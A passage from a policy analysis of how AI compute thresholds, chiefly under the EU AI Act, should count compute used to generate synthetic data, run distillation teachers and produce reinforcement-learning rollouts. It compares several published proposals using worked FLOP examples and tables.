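A regulator could count some generation compute and leave out the rest. Erben and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They would count the compute used for rollouts that a model produces during its own training, but not for reusable text, which a developer can store and use to train any model. They call these rollouts model-dependent because their value depends on the current state of the model in training.

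### The two-question test

Erben and colleagues start from the presumption that all computation directly contributing to updates of the final model's weights should count. When a technique is hard to classify, they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. Ordinary training counts under the first question, even if it changes only some of the weights. AlphaGo Zero's searches count under the second, as does active learning, in which the developer keeps choosing new training examples based on how the model is doing. Some methods train two models against each other, with one producing fakes and the other learning to spot them. Because each model improves in response to the other, Erben and colleagues would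 count the compute for training both.

For synthetic pre-training text, the answer to both questions is usually no. When a teacher model writes a textbook chapter, no weight in the student changes, and the chapter would be the same if the student didn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues would count only the student's training on the chapter. They put generating the chapter in the same category as data preprocessing, which they also exclude.

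This test can decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example, a teacher model used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept 1 trillion. The student's total would be 3.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP under this test, compared with 1.18 × 10²⁵ if all the generation counted. If the developer had instead used the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the student's own rollouts, all of it would count, and the student would exceed the EU's threshold.

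Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act weighs against leaving out reusable data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) relies on the recital to conclude that fine-tuning compute probably counts in the EU. The recital lists synthetic data generation beside fine-tuning and does not distinguish reusable from model-dependent data, so it is hard to count fine-tuning but exclude synthetic data generation.

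The European Commission consulted the pool of experts behind the study but still decided to count the compute used to generate private data. It will apply the act this way for now, although it says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

### Reuse and contribution

The main premise of the argument for leaving out reusable data is that it outlasts the training run. A developer can generate it months in advance, store it, sell it, or use it to train several quite different models. Erben and colleagues conclude that generating such data is a separate process, closer to creating a dataset than to training a model. DeepSeek reused its reasoning traces, training six models on the same 800,000 samples.

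Reuse affects how to divide the compute among models, but the compute still contributed to each model trained on the data. A student model learns just as much from a set of worked solutions if five other students train on the same set. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists synthetic data generation, along with distillation and reward models, among the uses of compute that affect performance but existing metrics miss.

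Model weights are reusable too. When a developer merges several models trained from the same base model, Erben and colleagues count the base model's training once and add the separate training of each version. They include the base model's training even though the base model may be useful for many other projects. They could distinguish weights from datasets because the weights end up inside the final model, but that difference concerns how the compute reaches the model, not reuse.

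Dividing the generation compute equally among students would also produce odd results. In the example above, the student's total is 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the generation compute included. If the developer trained a second student on the same data and split the generation compute between them, the first student's total would fall to 7.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, even though its weights and abilities had not changed.

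If a compute count is meant to indicate capability, every model's count should include all the compute used to generate its synthetic training data. Dividing that compute among the models that share the data makes sense for a different purpose, such as totaling a company's compute use without double counting.

### Human-written and purchased data

Erben and colleagues regard synthetic data as similar to human-written data, which takes no compute to generate. Suppose one developer pays mathematicians to write a million solutions and another generates equally good ones with a model. The models trained on these solutions may be equally capable, but only the second developer has extra compute to report.

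This is unfair, but a compute count already leaves out the value of good human data, and excluding generated data would leave out more. The amounts of human and generated data also differ greatly. A person who writes 1,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 500,000 years to write the 1 trillion tokens that the student model in the example trained on. A developer can get that much text from a model by buying chip time, which is the kind of investment that compute thresholds track.

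Erben and colleagues would also treat data that a company generates itself the same way as data that it buys. Otherwise a developer could lower its compute total by paying a supplier to run the teacher model. They see better data from either source as an efficiency gain, like any other improvement in data quality, and would count only the compute used to train on it.

Treating acquired and self-generated data equally is a good principle, but it doesn't favour exclusion, because a regulator could also count both. Counting both is difficult because a company that buys or downloads a dataset often can only guess how much compute went into it, while one that generates its own data can check its records. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a preference-tuning dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is undisclosed. A seller could supply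 a FLOP figure with the data, though the buyer would have to trust it.

### The burden of keeping track

Developers discard different shares of the data they generate, so two equally useful samples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Erben and colleagues say this makes it impossible to establish a consistent amount of compute per sample.

A regulator needs the total number of tokens the teacher generated for the project and the teacher's number of active parameters, not a consistent amount of compute per sample. A developer that runs its own teacher can record both numbers, however many samples it later rejects.

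*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft EU guidelines, argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. It says that developers are unlikely to use a whole generated dataset in the final mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the parts they do use is technically infeasible.

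The argument for leaving out reusable data is most convincing for data that a company has built up over years, with several models rewriting or extending the same documents, and less so for a single large generation job with a known teacher model. If a developer uses a random tenth of such a job's dataset, a tenth of the generation compute is a reasonable estimate. If it picks the best tenth, the rest looks like rejected samples, so the compute for the whole dataset should count. The same submission supports compute as a practical metric partly because developers must already track it for other purposes, such as calculating energy use. Those records would help, although they may not show which dataset each job produced.

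A minimum size would reduce the burden without excluding all reusable data. Erben and colleagues already propose one for the operations they do count. Under their proposal, developers could skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for the figures.

If applied to synthetic data, this rule would exempt most known cases. Phi-4 would be right at the limit, because generating its synthetic data took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is 20 per cent of the two combined. Reported totals would be less precise near the threshold, since a developer could report just under 10²⁵ FLOP when the true total was almost 1.25 × 10²⁵.

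### Hard cases

The test works well for a textbook chapter or an ordinary training step. It is harder to apply to data that is both reusable and model-dependent, which includes much of the data from search, distillation and reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues consider AlphaGo Zero's self-play the clearest case for counting the compute used to generate data. They argue that the positions were useful for training because of the network's state at that moment, and would be much less useful to an entirely different model. This is true of the early games, which a nearly random network played. But the last games are records of superhuman play, and a new network could learn by imitating them, as earlier Go programs learned from human experts. The data therefore depended on the network's state when it was generated, but other programs could still use it.

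#### A frozen teacher

Distillation raises a different problem, because Erben and colleagues count the compute for running a frozen teacher (one whose weights no longer change) when it supplies probabilities to a student, but not when it writes text. The text is sampled from the same kind of probabilities, and the teacher uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token either way.

In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter teacher and a 40-billion-parameter student, the student's total under the test depends heavily on what the teacher supplies. If the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens for the student, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher instead processes 10 trillion tokens of existing text and supplies probabilities, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

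It is also unclear why those probabilities pass the test. For a fixed text, a frozen teacher gives the same probabilities regardless of the student's current state, so a developer can store them and reuse them for other students. The full set would be hard to store, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 10 trillion tokens of text would take 2 exabytes (2 million terabytes). Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position, at six bytes each, would reduce this to 3 petabytes, which a large company could store.

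The answer is clearer when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, as in the final stage of Beam's training, because the teacher's output then depends on what the student currently writes. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the open challenges for their guidance, which suggests that they see the general case as unsettled.

#### Preference pairs

For preference tuning, Erben and colleagues work through the method used for Tülu 405B and classify each product.

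| Product | Classification | Compute counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from outside models | Reusable | No |
| Answers from the reference model | Reusable | No |
| Ratings from an outside model | Reusable | No |
| Selected pairs of better and worse answers | Reusable | No |
| Reference model's probabilities for those answers | Not reusable | Yes |
| Trained model's probabilities for those answers | Not reusable | Yes |

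Erben and colleagues classify the reference model's own answers as reusable because other developers can train on the text. This is surprising because the answers show the mistakes that model makes just before the training meant to correct them, so they seem to depend on its current state. The researchers do count the compute used to calculate the reference model's probabilities, which are of little use to other developers, even though a developer can also calculate and store them before training starts.

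The outside model's ratings are easier to classify as reusable, since anyone who has the answers can use them. But if the same outside model did the same work grading new rollouts during reinforcement learning, it would be scoring the latest attempts of the model being trained, and its compute would probably count toward the threshold.

A developer can also move gradually from one case to the other. It could collect answers once and train on them, or collect a fresh set from the updated model ten times. *INTELLECT-2* collected new answers at every step. Shorter rounds tie the data more closely to the model's current state, but there is no obvious point at which the compute should start to count. A rule that depended on the number of rounds would encourage developers to use fewer, larger ones.

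#### Rollouts saved for a successor

Under the test, the compute used to generate rollouts during reinforcement learning counts toward the model that generated them. If the developer saves the successful rollouts and trains a successor on them, starting from new weights, the compute used to generate them does not count toward the successor's total, because the rollouts depended on the old model's state and not on the successor's.

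Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate rollouts for a model that it never releases. It then trains a new model on the best rollouts and on ordinary text, using 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for updates, and releases that model. The released model's total under the test is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the saved rollouts would raise it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the first model is never released, the compute for its rollouts wouldn't appear in any released model's total.

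The successor might learn less from saved rollouts than from its own attempts. Qwen3-8B, for example, got worse after training on text from DeepSeek-R1. But a successor from the same company may write in a similar style, and successful solutions to very hard tasks are valuable when the new model can't yet produce any. Erben and colleagues themselves warn that every definition encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, and training a successor on saved rollouts looks like such a design.

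#### Conversations with customers

When a company trains a new model on an older model's conversations with paying users, the two-question test excludes the compute used to generate the original answers. That seems right, but the best reason to exclude it is that the company generated the answers to serve customers, not that the text is reusable.

Counting those answers could also produce absurd totals. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day to write 1 trillion tokens for customers. If the company later chose a few of the conversations for training, and the rest counted as rejected samples, 50 days of service would add 10²⁵ FLOP to the new model's total. The company didn't generate the unselected conversations to find good training data, so the usual reason for counting rejected samples doesn't apply.

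A rule based on purpose would handle this case and the saved rollouts better than one based on reusability. Compute would count if a developer used it to make or select training data for the current model or a later one. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a free service that a company runs mainly to collect conversations, and regulators would need evidence of why the company ran it.

### Data that anyone can download

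Erben and colleagues support their broader exclusion by arguing that it is difficult to tell whether a model wrote part of a dataset and to guess which model it was. The European Commission gives a similar reason for exempting public synthetic data.

The exemption is close to unavoidable for text collected from the open web. A developer that downloads billions of pages can't find out how many came from a language model, let alone how many drafts the model's users threw away. To count the compute used to generate that text, the developer would have to make up both figures.

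The reason is weaker for a dataset whose documentation describes how its creators made it. UltraFeedback's users can know that it is synthetic and which models contributed, but not how much compute the closed models used. This obstacle disappears when the documentation gives the teacher model's size and the number of tokens generated.

A public dataset that any developer can train on gives none of them a special advantage, which is another reason to exempt it, even when everyone knows where the data came from. A regulator that wants to find the most advanced models can ignore such data because it shouldn't change their ranking much. This reasoning doesn't work for a regulator concerned with a fixed level of dangerous ability, since public data can help many models reach that level at once. That regulator would need to lower the threshold as public data improved.

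Counting the compute used to generate public data could also burden the wrong developers. Suppose a large company publishes a dataset that took 10²⁵ FLOP to generate, and a university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on it. The university might use less than 10²² FLOP itself, but counting the dataset's compute too would put its model over the EU's threshold. Developers might then avoid good public datasets, and companies would have less reason to publish them.

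### Data the developer published itself

None of these reasons applies well to a company that generates a dataset, publishes it and immediately trains on it, because the company paid for the compute and had the data before anyone else. The Commission's exemption appears to cover this case anyway.

Publishing a dataset lets competitors use it too. If the dataset consists of excellent worked solutions, that may deter a leading company from publishing it just to stay under a threshold. But competitors gain much less from data that is useful mainly to the model that generated it. On the earlier assumption of 4 trillion tokens, all of Beam's rollouts would take up about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. A company could post something similar online and claim the exemption, even though rollouts are the kind of generation that Erben and colleagues would most clearly count. The exemption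 requires only that the data be publicly accessible, so the company might also try a licence that forbids competitors from training on it.

A narrower exemption would leave out public resources but still count those that the same developer released shortly before training. If the period were one year, a company that published a dataset in January and trained on it in March would have to count the compute used to generate it, while another company that trained on it in March would not. The publisher's total would be the same as if it had kept the data private, so the rule would neither reward nor punish publication.

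The time limit matters because a developer's head start fades. After a year, competitors have had plenty of time to use the data, and a permanent rule would leave the data's creator worse off than everyone else. It would also require companies to track every dataset they had ever released. But the period has to be long enough to discourage developers from waiting it out. If it were only a month, a developer could publish its data, work on something else for a few weeks and then start training.

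The rule would also have to cover subsidiaries, contractors and anyone else who generates the data on the developer's behalf. Even then, two companies could each publish a dataset and train on the other's. If each had used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generation, neither would have to count that compute. A regulator would struggle to prove that they had agreed to do this, although publishing would also give their data to every other competitor.

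The exemption for open resources should also apply only to the resource that is itself open. If a company downloads a public teacher model and runs it to generate a private dataset, the company should count the forward passes it ran, but not the teacher's earlier training, which took place elsewhere.

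## How far back the count should reach

A regulator that counts the compute used to run a teacher model also has to decide whether to count the compute used to train it. The teacher's outputs are valuable only because of that training. But a developer trains a teacher once and may then use it to train many students and serve millions of customers, so adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total could put almost any model over a threshold. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute unless the student contains the teacher's weights.

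### Cheap traces from an expensive teacher

Leaving out the teacher's training is hardest to defend when the student needs very little generated data. By the lowest of the earlier estimates, DeepSeek used about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the 800,000 samples for its distilled models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the teacher, R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 8,500 times as much.

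The same gap appears in the invented example if the 40-billion-parameter student trains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and only 10 billion tokens of traces from the 400-billion-parameter teacher, and no traces are discarded. Generating the traces takes 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which adds 0.2 per cent to the student's own 3.6 × 10²⁴, so the total is almost the same as for a student trained without traces.

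Traces take little compute to generate because they record only the end of a long process. The teacher model learned which steps lead to a right answer from trillions of tokens, and often from many failed attempts. The student model is trained only on the steps that worked. It still needs its own pre-training to make use of them, and it doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities. For example, training on a set of mathematics solutions won't improve its grasp of law much.

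*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives a commercial example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this figure left out the cost of training R1, from which V3 had partly learned. The accounting can also become circular, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model.

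A developer could exploit the gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses to produce a marketable student below it. In the example, the developer would keep the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP teacher private and sell a student with a total of 3.61 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

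### The distillation scaling law

These cases show that a student can benefit from a teacher's training at little extra cost, but not how much of the teacher's compute its total should include. The best controlled evidence comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who estimate the compute for distillation as:

total ≈ 3 × F(S) × D + F(T) × (a × D + b × 3 × P)

F(S) and F(T) are the FLOP the student and teacher each use per token in a forward pass, about 2 per parameter. D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and P is the number the teacher trained on. The switch a is 1 if the count includes running the teacher and 0 if not, and b does the same for training the teacher. The last column applies the formula to the first invented example, in which the student trains on 10 trillion tokens from the teacher.

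| Running the teacher (a) | Training the teacher (b) | When a developer might use this setting | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The teacher and its outputs already exist | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 0 | The teacher exists, or the developer needs it for customers anyway | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 0 | 1 | The developer must train a teacher but can reuse its outputs for many students | 3.84 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher for a single student | 4.64 × 10²⁵ |

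Busbridge and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on English web text to find out what makes a good teacher model. In the first, six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters taught students of many sizes, with student compute held at fixed levels. In the second, they held the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training length for a given amount of teacher compute. The third combined ten teachers with students of five sizes. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and each teacher had trained on a different part of the text from its students.

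The resulting formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1 per cent from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training tokens matter only through their effect on the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which it becomes too hard for the student to imitate and the student gets worse. The researchers call this the capacity gap. In some runs, the student ended up better than its teacher.

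Distillation's advantage over ordinary training, described earlier, lasts only up to a certain compute budget, which is larger for larger students. When the budget includes the teacher's training, distillation has no advantage over training the student directly on the data with the same total compute.

The two simplest rules therefore err in opposite directions. Including the teacher's training in the count overstates a distilled student's capability, because the student will be weaker than an ordinary model with the same total. Leaving out the teacher entirely understates the student's capability until the crossover, because up to that point the student will be stronger than an ordinary model with the same total.

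The finding about the teacher's loss is a problem for counting embodied compute, because two teachers with equal losses teach equally well even if one took far more compute to train. The difference can be large, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A student of a 2024 teacher could therefore have nine times as much teacher compute added to its total as a student of an equally good 2026 teacher. Because of the capacity gap, extra teacher compute can also raise a student's total while lowering its performance.

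These results come from small models and measure average error on web text. They may not hold for reasoning traces, where the teacher has already used a lot of compute to find rare solutions and the student is trained only on the successful attempts.

### Dividing the teacher's training among its students

The usual objection to counting the teacher's training is double counting. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher has six students and each student's total includes all 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the teacher's training, that training adds 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP across the six totals, six times what the developer used. As with shared synthetic data, this would distort an estimate of a company's total compute but matters less when a regulator classifies one model at a time.

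Over-inclusion is a bigger problem. Under full attribution, a student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers is assigned as much of the teacher's compute as one trained on 10 trillion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore exceed the EU's threshold after a few hours of fine-tuning.

Several other rules would reduce or otherwise change the teacher's contribution. The table applies them to two versions of the student. One is from the second invented example, in which the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. The other trains on 10 billion tokens of traces. Both totals start with the compute used to train the student and to generate all the tokens for it. The teacher has six students and generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, mostly for customers.

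| Rule for the teacher's training | Student with 10 trillion generated tokens | Student with 10 billion generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 × 10²⁵ | 3.61 × 10²⁴ |
| Full | 4.78 × 10²⁵ | 3.96 × 10²⁵ |
| Equal shares among six students | 1.78 × 10²⁵ | 9.61 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the teacher's output tokens | 1.54 × 10²⁵ | 3.61 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest contributing model, no sum | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

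As with generation compute, equal shares make a student's total depend on how many other students exist. With five students, the one that trained on the small set of traces would have a total of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. Adding a sixth student would bring that total below the threshold, even if the sixth were a tiny model that the developer trained in an hour and deleted. The rule also leaves out the teacher's customers, although the developer may have built the teacher mainly to serve them.

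Dividing the teacher's training compute by share of tokens fixes that problem but brings back the original one. The 10 billion tokens of traces are one ten-thousandth of the teacher's output, so the teacher's training adds almost nothing to the student's total, however valuable the traces are. The share also changes over time. If the teacher had written only 20 trillion tokens by the time the developer released the first student, and half of them were for that student, the student's total would have been 2.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP at release. That total would then have fallen as the teacher answered more customers.

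Erben and colleagues propose counting only the largest contributing model's compute when a developer assembles a new model from the weights of existing ones. Under their proposal, a mixture of experts built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, because they think combining models mostly brings together existing abilities. Extending the rule to teacher models would avoid double counting, and the result wouldn't change when more people used the teacher.

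But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Suppose a student and its three teachers each took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would count 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although the four models took 3.6 × 10²⁵ in total. The rule also treats the two students in the table identically, even though one trained on a hundred times as much generated text.

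### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues count all the compute that a developer uses to develop a model, including compute for training a teacher, curating data and training alternative versions that the developer later discards. Their rule depends on who paid for the teacher's compute, so they do not have to divide it. They want to stop developers from moving work into exempt activities.

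The student's total then depends on where its teacher came from. If the same developer trained the teacher for the project, the total for the student in the second example is at least 4.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer downloaded a free teacher that someone else had trained, the total is 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it bought the teacher's outputs from another company, it would have to estimate the compute behind them from what it knows about the service and the market price of compute. The proposal doesn't specify whether that estimate should include a share of the teacher's training.

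These different totals make sense if the aim is to prevent evasion, since the first developer could otherwise move most of its compute into training the teacher. They make less sense as forecasts of capability, because the student is the same in every case. Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for cost, which would partly reduce the difference. A company that sells access to a teacher has to recover the cost of training it, so the price of the outputs may include some of that cost, even when the buyer can't find out how many FLOP the training used.

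The count needs to be limited by developer and by project. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so moving the teacher into a partner company wouldn't keep its compute out of the count. They would also let regulators count open resources that the same developer had released recently, for example in the six months before the new model's development began.

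The project is harder to define. A company might have trained the teacher two years earlier for customers, with no plan to use it for distillation. Casper and colleagues accept that some activities will be hard to classify, and ask developers for an itemised report that justifies each exclusion. The report would at least let the regulator see that a teacher existed, even if the developer left the teacher's training compute out of the total.

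### Counting everything that could have changed the model

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes the broadest definition. The essay argues for closing off the development of autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people. He would count every computation whose result could have changed the model, including the preparation of its data. If another model wrote some of the data, the count continues back through that model's training and data. It stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. For a distilled model, he explicitly includes the training of both the student and the larger teacher model.

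The definition identifies a set of computations, so each computation should count only once toward a given model's total. If a student has two teachers built on the same base model, the base model's training counts once. The same training can still count toward the totals of many different students.

Aguirre leaves out trial models that people choose to discard, which can greatly reduce the count. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate students with 10²⁴ FLOP each and keeps the best. Casper and colleagues would count all ten, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre would count only the winner's 10²⁴ FLOP if a person chose it. If a program chose it from test scores, Aguirre would presumably count all ten, because a different result for any of them could have changed which model the developer kept.

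The stopping point could also create a loophole. The 10 billion tokens of traces would make 1.25 million solutions of 8,000 tokens each. At ten minutes per solution, about 100 people could edit them all in a year. If the edits were significant enough to end the chain, a developer could remove the teacher's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the student's total for the price of the editors' wages.

Text from the open web causes the opposite problem. People post chatbot answers without changing them, so a strict reading would add each chatbot's training compute to the total for every model that later trains on those pages. Twenty chatbots with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would add 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre allows for approximations and uses the conventional total for a model trained on human-created data, but he doesn't explain how to treat a web collection that mixes human and chatbot text. An exemption for public data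 would solve most of this problem.

### Counting under a cap

Aguirre wants to use his definition for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, along with a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running a model. Of the two hypothetical student models, even the one with the larger total, 4.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would reach only about 5 per cent of the training cap. The definition has a stronger effect when each model is used to train the next.

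Earlier generations add little to the count while developers keep increasing their compute. If each model uses four times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together add less than a third to the latest model's own compute. Earlier generations matter much more under a cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on each new model and trains it partly on the previous model's outputs. If the count includes every earlier generation, the fifth model reaches the cap and the sixth exceeds it, although each model used only a fifth of the cap for its own development.

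Someone who wants to stop capabilities from rising might welcome that result. If the cap ignored teachers, a developer could train a model up to the limit, use it to teach another, and repeat. Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the gains would often diminish, because a student that learns only from a teacher's probabilities tends toward the teacher's loss as its own compute grows. But some students in those experiments outperformed their teachers, and training on generated solutions that pass an automatic check could improve a student further, since the checker can reject the teacher's mistakes.

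The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has much lower limits. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists reinforcement learning and self-play among the examples, which is a good reason to count rollouts. A frozen teacher writing text doesn't optimise any parameters, so the definition points toward leaving out both the text generation and the teacher's earlier training.

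How far back the count reaches could determine whether a developer may train a model. Suppose both invented models existed before the agreement took effect, and a developer now fine-tunes the 40-billion-parameter model once on 10 billion tokens of traces from the larger one.

| Compute included | FLOP | Result under the draft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning updates | 2.4 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
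| Updates and generation | 1.04 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Updates, generation and teacher's training | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited |

Counting the teacher's training would seem inconsistent with the rest of the draft, which doesn't count the student's own pre-training from before the agreement. It would also prohibit further training on the outputs of almost any large existing model, however small the student, unless the new international authority granted an exemption. Leaving out the teacher's training, however, could let developers transfer abilities from large models to smaller ones without approval.

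Scher and colleagues restrict training methods as well as total compute. They count data generation as one of the methods used to create advanced models, and runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. Developers of those runs must also submit all their code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run before it starts. Inspectors could therefore reject a distillation run whose compute was well below the cap. But in the table's first row, the fine-tuning is too small to require a report, so the inspectors might never see it.

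Under the EU's threshold, a developer can argue that a high total misrepresents its model, and the Commission can designate a capable model whose total is low. Under a cap, a developer has to know before training starts whether the model would be legal. This rules out splitting the teacher's compute equally or by tokens, because the student's total would then depend on what the teacher does later. A student could be illegal when its training began and legal a month later, once the teacher had generated enough answers for other people.

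### A separate rule for students

A regulator could instead check whether the teacher exceeded the threshold, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes that if the teacher exceeded the threshold, the student should be subject to the same duties as any model above it, even if the teacher was never released. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The student's developer would need to know only whether the teacher exceeded the threshold, not its exact compute, and a public list of covered models could provide that information.

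This rule would cover the 40-billion-parameter student in both versions of the example, including the one where it trained on the small set of traces. But without a minimum size, the rule would also cover a 1-billion-parameter student that learned from a few thousand answers.

The same paper suggests, as an alternative, lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. In the EU, it would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. Phi-4, which trained on text from GPT-4o, would be just over that threshold at about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the earlier estimates of its pre-training and generation compute are right.

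The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. It comes partly from students that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. In the paper's comparison of distilled and ordinary language models, the best distilled ones needed 60 per cent less compute for the same performance, a factor of 2.5. Its larger savings come from reinforcement learning, where a student helped by one group of teachers needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Busbridge and colleagues also found that the advantage disappears when the student has enough compute, so no single factor would fit every model.

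A factor of 2.5 would lower the EU's threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student with 10 billion tokens of traces would fall just below it. A threshold that applied to all distilled models would also treat students of weak and strong teachers alike.

Combining the two proposals would work better than either alone. The duties would cover a student if its teacher exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and its own total, including generation, exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. They would cover both versions of the 40-billion-parameter student. They would not cover a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and a few thousand traces, because its total would be about 9 × 10²² FLOP. The lower limit would still be somewhat arbitrary, but its only use would be to select which students of powerful teachers deserve attention.

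The rule would also have to deal with chains of students. If a covered teacher trains a small student below the lower limit, and that student trains a larger one, the larger model's immediate teacher is not covered. Passing covered status down every chain would eventually bring in nearly all models, especially if public data counted. A narrower rule could pass it down only when the same developer or its partners controlled the whole chain and the training data was private. That would catch a developer who inserted a small model to break the link, without requiring anyone to trace generated text across the internet.

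A regulator can test a teacher because it already exists, unlike a model that is still being planned. If tests show that a teacher can give dangerous help with biological weapons, for example, the regulator has a specific reason to check its students for the same ability. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's performance predicted its students' performance and that its training compute added nothing to the prediction, which supports using such tests. For a reporting threshold, the teacher's test results would therefore be a better guide than its embodied compute, which could serve as a fallback when no results are available.

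## Measuring and checking generation compute

A developer has to estimate generation compute, either from the tokens its models processed or from the chips they ran on. The European Commission accepts both methods, and any other that the developer expects to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

### Counting tokens

To estimate generation compute from token counts, the developer lists every model that helped write or grade the training data. For each model, the developer multiplies 2 by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens the model read or wrote, including those in rejected answers. The developer then adds the results to the compute used to update the student model's weights.

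In the second invented example, the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Suppose the teacher also processes 1 trillion tokens of prompts, and a grading model with 20 billion parameters processes all the prompts and answers.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher reads prompts | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10²³ |
| Teacher writes answers | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ |
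| Grader reads both | 2 × 20 billion × 11 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Student trains | 6 × 40 billion × 16 trillion | 3.84 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.31 × 10²⁵ |

Prompts and grading add about 10 per cent to the earlier total of 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which left them out.

Token counts are easy to collect. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record input, output, reasoning and cached tokens separately for every request. A developer could keep the same records for its own generation jobs.

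The figure for cached tokens matters most for agents. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, and the software resends the whole history at every step. The inputs add up to 420,000 tokens, but if the system caches its results from earlier steps, the model processes only 40,000 of them. A developer that ignored the cache would overstate the compute for this rollout about tenfold.

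### Counting chips

The Commission's formula for the second method is:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the job, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Suppose the developer in the example used 20,000 H100 chips for 94 days to generate the 10 trillion tokens. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for training. At 5 per cent utilisation, the job took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the token-based estimate for writing the answers.

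The result depends heavily on utilisation. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent, which is reasonable for training but would put this job at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A much smaller error could change which side of the EU's threshold the model falls on. At 3 per cent utilisation, generation would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student's total, excluding prompts and grading, would be 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

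The developer can calculate utilisation by dividing the tokens generated per second by the most the chips could generate. But this calculation relies on the token estimate's assumption of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the chip estimate just restates the token estimate. The developer can use one estimate to check the other only if utilisation is measured separately, such as with the chips' own activity counters.

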